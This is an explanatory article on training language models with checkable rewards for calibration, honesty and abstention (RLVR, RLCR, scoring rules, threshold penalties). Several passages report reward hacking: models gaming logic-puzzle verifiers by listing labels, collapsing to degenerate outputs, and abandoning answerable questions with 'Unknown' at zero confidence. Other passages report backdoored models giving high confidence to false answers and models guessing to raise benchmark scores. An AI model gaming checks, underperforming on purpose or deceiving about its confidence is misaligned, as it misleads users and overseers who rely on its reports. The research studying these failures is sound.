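# Checkable rewards for calibration, factuality, honesty and consistency in language models

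## Why some training goals can be checked and others only judged

A checkable reward is a training score that a program computes by comparing a language model's output with something fixed, such as a known answer, a proof, a software test or a record of what happened. Developers rely on these rewards to train models in mathematics and programming. Researchers have also tried to build them for behaviour that depends more on a model's values than on its skill, such as saying how sure it is, or admitting that it doesn't know something or took a shortcut. Most of what people mean by good values can't be checked this way, so a person or a second model has to judge the output, and either can make mistakes or be tricked.

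### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and picks each partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation to train the model. A training program asks the model the same question several times, gives each answer a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The program needs a way to score the answers, but it doesn't need an example answer for the model to copy.

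*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for all the answers to the same question, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. Older methods train a second neural network to predict the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that using the average instead saves memory.

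*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives an example in which four attempts at a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers are one standard deviation above the average (+1) and the two wrong ones are one below it (−1). If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question.

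In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks correctness and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### A sum and a request for advice

Suppose a model has to answer "What is 17 × 24?" and put its final answer in a marked place. A short program reads the number there and compares it with 408, so the tone of the answer doesn't affect the result. That program is a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct by checking it against a fact, a proof, a test or a record.

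Suppose instead that a user's brother wants to borrow £5,000, has not repaid the last loan, and the user asks whether to say yes. There is no correct answer like 408 to check the reply against. A good reply depends on what the user can afford and what the two of them are like, and two sensible friends might advise differently. To score a reply, the developer has to ask people or use a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. Some judges are ordinary chat models instructed to score answers. Others, known as reward models, are trained to score answers using pairs of better and worse ones.

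Judges and verifiers tend to err in opposite directions. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested both on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The rule-based verifier produced 10.4% false negatives (right answers it rejected) and no false positives, while the language model judge produced 33.6% false positives. False positives are usually worse for training, because the model can learn to repeat whatever was wrongly approved. Other researchers in the survey got judges to approve a reply consisting of a single colon. When they trained a model against a judge with a similar weakness, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

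*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with both kinds of reward. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used rules and test cases. It did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen them fail under large-scale training. An early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. For general requests, DeepSeek had no rules to apply, so it built one reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety from 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. The last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

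### What a verifier needs

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists three properties a verifier should have. It should be sound, meaning that its verdicts track the truth. It should also take far less computation to run than the answer took to produce. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, at 512 answers a step, required more than five million verdicts. Finally, it should be robust under optimization, so that a model trained against it cannot find a dependable way to earn reward for false claims. Robustness is the hard property to achieve, because many scorers do well on ordinary answers but badly on answers from a model that has had millions of tries to raise its score.

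Proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games come closest to having all three. The verifier gap is the difference between goals that have a reliable verifier and goals that only a judge can score.

How much does an imperfect scorer cost? Reddy M and Karmakar simulated the simplest kind of selection: draw N candidate answers, keep the one with the top score, and look at its true quality. In their model the score P and the true quality G both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. Then

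G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is noise unrelated to the score. Picking the highest P does nothing for Z, which still averages zero, so the winner's expected quality is ρ times the expected top score. A sound verifier has ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the simulated scorer delivered 50.2% of the sound verifier's gain. The number 4,096 is not special, since the formula gives one half for any N. Drawing more candidates can make up the loss, but for large N the weaker scorer needs roughly N⁴ of them to match what a sound verifier gets from N.

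Reddy M and Karmakar report that real scorers don't follow this pattern so neatly. In a test where the candidates were small computer programs, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 reached only 0.32 of the sound verifier's result at 4,096 candidates. Real model judges of Python code had a correlation of about 0.12 but still reached 0.74 at 32 candidates, because they picked out the top answers well even though their scores fitted the truth poorly overall. The figure of one half therefore illustrates the mechanism and should not be used as an estimate for any actual judge.

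The bell-curve model also leaves out the worst outcome, in which more optimization makes answers worse. Reddy M and Karmakar produced this outcome in a small GRPO run, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs for 400 steps. The rewards came from a deliberately crude scorer that looked at surface features of the code. The scorer's reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The true reward, measured by running each program's tests, rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the model settled on degenerate outputs about 17 tokens long. An otherwise identical run that used the tests as the reward finished at 0.460. This was a single run with a weak scorer, and better judges are less prone to this failure. In a separate selection test with up to 32 candidates, the stronger of two model judges showed no significant decline. It is still unknown whether a strong judge would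 remain reliable in full-scale training on tasks at the edge of its ability.

### Hard checks that measure the wrong thing

A program that checks responses can't be swayed by flattery, but it tests only what someone wrote it to test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. This can happen even when the verifier has no bugs, if the property it tests is a stand-in for the one the developer wanted.

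In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested whether the proposed rule labelled every listed train correctly. Instead of giving a rule, some models listed the label for each train, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east". These answers passed because every label was right. GPT-5 also wrote an answer that looked like a rule but only listed particular cars by name.

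Helff and colleagues addressed this with another hard check. They renamed the trains and cars, left their colours and other attributes alone, and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. By this measure, GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models without RLVR training took none, but they differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that RLVR causes shortcuts. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Two identical models were trained the same way except for the checker, and the one trained with the original checker began taking shortcuts while the one trained with the renamed test did not. The work covers only one family of logic puzzles.

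Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the rate of a verifier's errors matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger them. Random errors give the model no pattern to learn. One study flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. In another study, on arithmetic tasks, a flaw triggered by the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

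### From skills to values

Developers therefore train skills largely with hard checks and values largely with soft ones. If a model learns more dependably from a reward it cannot game, its skills may carry over to new situations more reliably than its good conduct does. This is a conjecture, since no experiment described here compares the two directly, but it raises the practical question of whether parts of good values can also be trained with hard checks.

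One reason to expect a benefit from checkable rewards is that they let a developer train for longer and still know what improved. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of DeepSeek's work, lists a reliable verifier, hard questions and enough computing power as the three things that made its gains possible. Progress is harder to interpret on goals that can only be judged. DeepSeek's last training stage raised its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness marked by a model judge, from 75.6 to 92.3. But the company had made the training pairs for its helpfulness reward with the same test's prompt format, so some of the rise may reflect a better fit to how the judge scores answers. A reward for accurate statements of confidence, for example, would leave less room for that doubt, because the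 answers to the underlying questions are right or wrong regardless of how a judge would score them.

The checkable part of a value may be a poor stand-in for the rest of it. Improvement on checkable tasks also does not automatically carry over to other tasks. When DeepSeek trained an intermediate model on reasoning with reinforcement learning, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. A faulty check could even do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that reward hacking in realistic training led to broader misalignment, meaning bad behaviour well outside the hacked tasks. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking. Some think the behaviour comes from earlier training, while others think reinforcement learning amplifies it. If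 reinforcement learning does amplify it, an exploitable reward for honesty might teach a model to game honesty tests.

### Calibration, truthfulness, honesty and consistency

Nobody can write a checker for "good values" as a whole, so attempts start from narrower properties, such as calibration. A model states its confidence by writing, next to each answer, the probability that the answer is right. It is calibrated if these probabilities match the share of answers that are correct, so seven in ten of the answers marked 70% should be correct. Checking this requires many answers and an answer key, and certain scoring formulas turn calibration into a reward.

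A model is truthful when what it says is true, and honest when it says what it believes. If it says the capital of Australia is Canberra, it is truthful, and we can check the answer in an atlas. If it has mistakenly learned that the capital is Sydney and answers "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. Honesty is much harder to reward because we can't look up what a model believes.

A model is consistent if it gives similar answers to prompts that differ only in ways that should not matter. For example, it should name the same capital of Australia whether or not the user first says they always thought it was Sydney. A program can test this by comparing the two replies, without knowing the right answer.

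Training a model for one of these properties may not produce the others, because a model can have any one of them alone. For example, a model that knows the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions could reply at random and mark each reply 50%. It would be calibrated, but about half its replies would be false, they would often change when the questions were reworded, and none would report what the model believes.

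A model can also be truthful without being honest, calibrated or consistent, though this case is odder. Suppose a model believes that Australia's capital is Sydney but writes "Canberra" because training rewarded that word. Its answer is true, but the model is not being honest. If it also gives such answers 60% confidence when all of them are right, it is poorly calibrated, and if it declines to answer when the question is written in capital letters, it is inconsistent.

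A model can be honest, always reporting its beliefs faithfully, even if those beliefs are false, are held with 99% confidence, and change to match whichever city the user mentioned last. A shop's assistant could be perfectly consistent and still tell every customer, however they ask and with 99% confidence, that a faulty heater is safe, while believing the safety report that says otherwise.

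## Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

Calibration is a good first candidate for a checkable reward because checking it requires only an answer key. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combined correctness and stated confidence into a single score and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Several groups have since extended the reward, looked for ways to exploit it or tried to repair its weaknesses.

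### What a right-or-wrong score teaches

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of correctly naming a minor poet's birthplace. Under RLVR, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing always scores at least as well as declining. "Leeds" and "possibly Leeds, but I'm not sure" earn the same score, so nothing in the training discourages the model from sounding certain.

Damani and colleagues measured the result on Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After RLVR training, they asked the model for its confidence as a number, and almost all its replies fell between 0.9 and 1. On types of questions it had not been trained on, the answers it marked between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only about 30% of the time. A score that ignores confidence would explain why RLVR doesn't correct overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues from theory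 that RLVR also causes overconfidence.

### Subtracting the squared error

Under RLCR, the model writes an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. The checker marks the answer's correctness as 1 or 0, and the model receives

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². A right answer with full confidence therefore earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and any answer with zero confidence earns 0.

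Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The average reward is

p × (2q − q²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²,

because 1 − (1 − q)² equals 2q − q² and the two pq² terms cancel. Another way to write this is p² − (q − p)². The part after the minus sign is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right, and the most it can earn is p².

Take a model with a 70% chance of being right. It earns 0.45 on average if it states 50%, 0.49 if it states 70%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. (Once the model has written an answer, that answer is simply right or wrong. The 70% is the best estimate available to something with limited information and computing time.)

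A score is a proper scoring rule if its average is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score is proper, but the model also chooses which answer to give, so the training reward must favor the likelier answer too. With the reward that Damani and colleagues study, a calibrated model receives an average reward of p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore averages 0.49, while one with a 40% chance averages 0.16. They prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives its likeliest answer and states the true chance that it is right.

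A model rewarded only on the Brier score can earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, and it can produce wrong answers at will. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term and trained on the Brier score alone, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

### Why the logarithmic score fails

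The best-known proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, or log loss, and it might seem a natural replacement for the Brier term. A right answer would then earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). Suppose the model has a 30% chance on some question. If it tries its best and states 30%, it expects

0.3 × (1 + ln 0.3) + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31.

An honest attempt would not earn more than that by stating a different confidence. But the model could write nonsense and state a confidence of 0.1%, which earns ln 0.999, or about −0.001, so training would favour the nonsense. Under RLCR, the honest attempt earns 0.09 and the nonsense about 0, so the model should keep trying.

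Damani and colleagues found that, in general, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the scoring rule's penalty for a right answer minus its penalty for a wrong one, at every confidence level q. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

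Damani and colleagues then tested the exploit on a guessing game. Each round had five options with hidden probabilities. The model saw up to five earlier draws and could either predict the next one or enter an invalid option with confidence 0. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model soon entered the invalid option nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier score, its accuracy reached 34.4% and it stayed well calibrated. On realistic questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR. They suggested that the exploit depends on the data and the size of the model, and might not appear on many datasets.

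### What RLCR changed in practice

Their main experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each training question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the 20,000 questions had both relevant paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so that training would include questions the model could not reliably answer. A program compared each answer with the key by exact string match. The model had to write a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence.

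The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, Damani and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0.37 means confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six unfamiliar datasets | ECE on six unfamiliar datasets |
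|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR's figures are almost exactly what a model would get by always claiming certainty. With 63% of its answers right, such a model would have a 37-point gap between confidence and accuracy. RLCR nearly closed this gap on HotpotQA, and its accuracy was less than one point lower. The second-model baseline came close, but it requires training and running another model with 7 billion parameters.

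The pattern was similar in mathematics, where the training set had 15,000 problems with numerical answers. ECE was 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.9% and 72.7%). The second model also reached 0.10, so RLCR's only advantage there was that it took less compute.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its doubts. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR model to write the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model scored 0.09 without any analysis.

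On the unfamiliar datasets, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science, RLVR made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the error. An ECE of 0.21 is still high for anyone relying on the model's stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues drew several answers to the same question, the confidences for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. Training on mathematics may also transfer poorly to factual questions. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that an RLCR model trained on mathematics stayed well calibrated on competition problems but much less so on NQ, a set of factual questions.

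A model that is right 60% of the time can get a perfect ECE of zero by stating 60% confidence in every answer, but this doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who always says roughly 50% gets a lower ECE than one who reports the true probability of every event. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.50 after RLVR and 0.69 after RLCR.

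The RLCR reward, by contrast, is higher when a model's confidence matches its chance of being right on each question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Stating 60% confidence on every question earns an average reward of 0.36. Stating 90% on the first half and 30% on the second earns 0.45, the average of 0.81 and 0.09. In principle, RLCR training should therefore teach a model to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

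### Which rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the name "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly in order to look calibrated. They worked out which rewards rule it out. Their framework covers any scheme with one reward for right answers and another for wrong answers, both depending on the stated confidence. A scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

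- A right answer earns more when the stated confidence is higher, and a wrong answer earns less.
- For any true chance of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states that chance.
- The average reward of a model that states its true chance rises as that chance rises.

The second condition is proper scoring, and Tan and colleagues show that the first is redundant. The logarithmic score breaks the third, which they call best effort. Under a scheme that breaks it, a model with, for example, a 60% chance of being right might get a higher reward if its chance were 20%. It can lower its chance to 20% by answering properly a third of the time and writing gibberish otherwise.

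A quick test of a proper scoring scheme is whether a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as stated confidence approaches zero. Suppose a scheme called "Brier-k" counts the Brier penalty k times as much as RLCR does. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong answer earns 0, so the scheme passes only if k is at most 1. RLCR has k = 1, the highest value that passes. Doubling the penalty to improve calibration would make the scheme fail. With k = 2, a calibrated model's expected reward is 2p² − p, where p is its chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer with confidence near zero.

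Tan and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under each scheme. The accuracies below come from their version of HotpotQA, in which they randomly removed two source passages from each question.

| Scheme | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Non-hackable? | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Weakly | 62.7% | 21.0% |
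| Brier score alone | −(1 − q)² | −q² | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log loss alone | ln q | ln(1 − q) | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | No | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | No | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | Yes | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier-log hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | Yes | 61.1% | 19.2% |

The correctness-only reward counts as weakly non-hackable because wrong answers never receive a higher reward than correct ones, but it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately.

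### Models that gave up on hard questions

The drops in accuracy match the theory. Under Brier-2, a calibrated model earns more reward by attempting a question than by giving up only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Under Log-1, the threshold is about 65%. Brier-2 reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, and Log-1 reduced it further on both. If these rewards simply trained less well, we would have no particular reason to expect the losses to concentrate on the questions where giving up earns more reward.

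On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both schemes reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even on easy problems that the correctness-only model solved 53% of the time. The drop was larger than expected from the thresholds alone, possibly because the model was less likely to solve these problems early in training, when it was learning whether attempting an answer increased its reward. On the original HotpotQA, with all its source passages, accuracy hardly changed. This is consistent with earlier work by Damani and colleagues, who did not find the exploit on realistic questions.

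Tan and colleagues found that by the end of training, the affected model gave replies such as "Unknown" with confidence 0. Such replies would mislead nobody, so the phrase "answering wrongly on purpose" makes the behavior sound more sinister than it is. The harm is that the model stops attempting questions it could often have answered. A developer may not notice, because overall accuracy can still rise during training if the model improves on the questions it still attempts.

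Tan and colleagues made the logarithmic score safe by reducing its weight to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which satisfies the conditions for any confidence above 1/203. Accuracy then stayed at the level reached with a correctness-only reward. To cover the remaining cases, they suggest limiting stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203. They also prove that penalties tied to an abstention threshold, averaged over all thresholds, belong to the same safe family.

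Safe schemes can still differ in which errors they penalize most. RLCR penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points as much as understating it by 20 points. Tan and colleagues designed schemes that penalize one more than the other. In a medical application, it might be better to penalize overstatement more, even if the model ends up underconfident. Across three small models, rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more overconfident models. The main exception was a Qwen3 run in which many replies broke the required format.

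A non-hackable scheme can still train a model badly. The Brier-log hybrid passes all three conditions, but on the easy DeepMath problems it reached only 33.1% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for a reward based only on correctness. The conditions establish which behaviour earns the most reward, but they can't guarantee that training will produce it.

### Getting a model to use the whole scale

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces sometimes, and many models almost never state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also had high confidence. They prove that the training signal for each confidence value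 is at most proportional to how often the model writes that value. If a model writes "95%" in 99 cases out of 100, training can rarely reward it for writing "40%".

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model shifted its confidence between a few high values until the average was about right, but it did not learn to separate good answers from bad ones. When it moved from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

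These results are less favourable than those of Damani and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5-7B model used most of the confidence scale after training on HotpotQA. The starting model may account for part of the difference. When Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3-8B, AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.58, compared with 0.53 after RLVR. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a clearer failure on the larger Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps with an RLCR-style reward, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence against the method, but they suggest that it needs care to work.

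Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that it already uses the whole confidence scale when reinforcement learning begins. Across 16 benchmarks, CalibSFT reduced calibration error and improved AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar accuracy.

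*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes having models write their confidence as a number. In its experiments, models trained with RLCR and similar methods effectively used fewer than ten distinct confidence values. The paper's method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and takes the relative probability of the "high" token as the confidence. This probability varies smoothly, so the training program can calculate directly how to change the model's parameters to improve it, whereas reinforcement learning has only a score for the number the model wrote. The paper reports that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and code. However, an application needs access to token probabilities to show users a confidence.

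*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already trained models directly, without reinforcement learning, while keeping the confidence as text. It computes the average Brier penalty over every number from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and adjusts the model to reduce that average. The answer is fixed before the penalty applies, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by answering wrongly on purpose. On HotpotQA, the method reduced the ECE of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.48 to 0.04. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, another sign that results on one model do not carry over reliably to others.

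### Keeping accuracy while improving calibration

In theory, RLCR does not reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues measured a loss of less than one point on HotpotQA, but others have found larger losses. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics with either RLCR or RLVR. RLCR scored 2.0 points below RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points below on a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

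*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes the loss to a conflict between the two goals, since parameter changes that improve calibration can work against those that improve accuracy. Its method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness and scores the confidence separately. In Fan and colleagues' formula, the confidence earns more reward the closer it is to a target that combines this answer's correctness with the average accuracy of all attempts at the question.

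DCPO measures closeness by the absolute difference, and Tan and colleagues object that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the target is an equal mix of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the model's 70% chance of being right. The target is then 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. The average absolute difference is smallest when the model reports 0.85, so the model scores best by overstating its chance by 15 points. If the difference were squared, the best report would be 0.7. DCPO may still work well in practice, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports much better calibration at the same accuracy, but DCPO does not have RLCR's guarantee.

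Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, asks the model for a second number, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. If the answer is right, the model loses reward when the two confidences differ, and if the answer is wrong, it loses reward for having been confident in the reasoning. On Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost relative to RLVR, scoring 56.5% on mathematics against 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for RLVR, and its ECE on unfamiliar datasets was 0.16 against 0.20 for RLCR.

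The checker in RL-ARC still evaluates only the final answer, so the second number is not a verified judgment of the reasoning. Maximizing the formula also shows that the extra penalties move the best confidence in the answer below the true chance of being right. Some of the improvement over RLCR may therefore come from lowering confidence in general, which helps when models start out overconfident.

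Some questions have more than one plausible answer. A patient's symptoms may fit several illnesses, for example, and a doctor would want to see the probability of each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to such questions by having the model list several answers, each with its own confidence, and averaging the Brier penalties. On a medical dataset, the model listed three diagnoses per patient, of which 0.77 were correct on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from an ordinary RLCR model. However, its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

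### What a calibrated model can still do

RLCR trains a model to predict whether a checker will mark its answers correct, and the checker is sometimes wrong. If the answer key has "United Kingdom" and the checker rejects "UK", a model that learns well will lower its confidence in correct answers of that kind. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Damani and colleagues used only mathematics problems with numerical answers because a program can check those almost perfectly.

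The reward also does not depend on what the answers are used for. Suppose a model picks out bank customers for a fraudster and estimates each one's probability of falling for the scam. If 80% of the customers it rates at 80% hand over their money, and its other estimates are just as accurate, the model is perfectly calibrated. It would earn full reward in calibration training, even though its calibration makes it more useful to the fraudster.

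A model that is well calibrated on test questions may still report its confidence dishonestly elsewhere. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes experiments on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When asked how likely their answers were to be true, these models could give high ratings to false answers. RLCR would penalize such ratings only if the trigger appeared during training, on questions with an answer key.

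## Rewarding a model for declining to guess

RLCR lets a model report low confidence in a doubtful answer, but the model still has to give the answer. Sometimes "I don't know" is more useful. For example, someone who asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug gets little help from an answer given with 20% confidence. Training a model to decline requires a reward under which declining sometimes scores higher than guessing, and under the usual right-or-wrong score it never does.

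### Why guessing wins

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Some such errors are hard to avoid when a model first learns from text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will make up at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. That doesn't explain why the model still guesses after later training, when it could say that it doesn't know.

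Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how they are graded. A test that marks replies only right or wrong gives a higher average score for a guess than for "I don't know". This holds for any question and any beliefs about the answer, because some answer always has a chance of being right and abstaining never scores a point. If two models differ only in that one declines when unsure and the other guesses, the guesser scores higher on average on every such test, although it states more falsehoods.

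Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a model judge marks replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts. They argue that a few extra tests for made-up answers can't outweigh the incentive these benchmarks create to guess. Giving models a search tool doesn't remove that incentive either, since a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing.

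The argument shows what the scores reward, but not how much of the guessing they cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* names two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but does not separate them by experiment, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out.

### A penalty with a stated threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose resembles negative marking in exams. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold that the question states in its instructions. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns

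p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

The penalty at t = 0.75 is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance it would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. A threshold of 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading, while a threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9.

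Several exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers had also used them to test language models, mostly without telling the model the size of the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does better if the penalty is harsh and worse if it is mild, so developers have no neutral way to choose how cautious to make a model. Once the question states t, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when the chance of being right is above t and otherwise decline. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for probabilities. Kalai and colleagues would like mainstream benchmarks to adopt the scheme, including SWE-bench, which tests whether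 a model can fix real software.

### From many thresholds to one score

The exam penalty and RLCR look like different ideas, but one leads to the other. Suppose that a model writes an answer with a stated confidence q, and a program then shows the answer if q is at least t and prints "I don't know" if it is lower. Training need not pick one threshold. It can average the exam score over all of them, with a weight w(t) for how much each threshold matters. An answer counts only at thresholds up to q, so the averages are

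right answer: ∫₀^q w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

Now choose w(t) = 2(1 − t), which gives lenient thresholds more weight than strict ones. In the second integral the factor 1 − t cancels and leaves 2t. The rewards become

right answer: 2q − q²

wrong answer: −q².

This is RLCR's reward. If every threshold gets equal weight instead, the reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. That is the Brier-log hybrid from the comparison of safe schemes.

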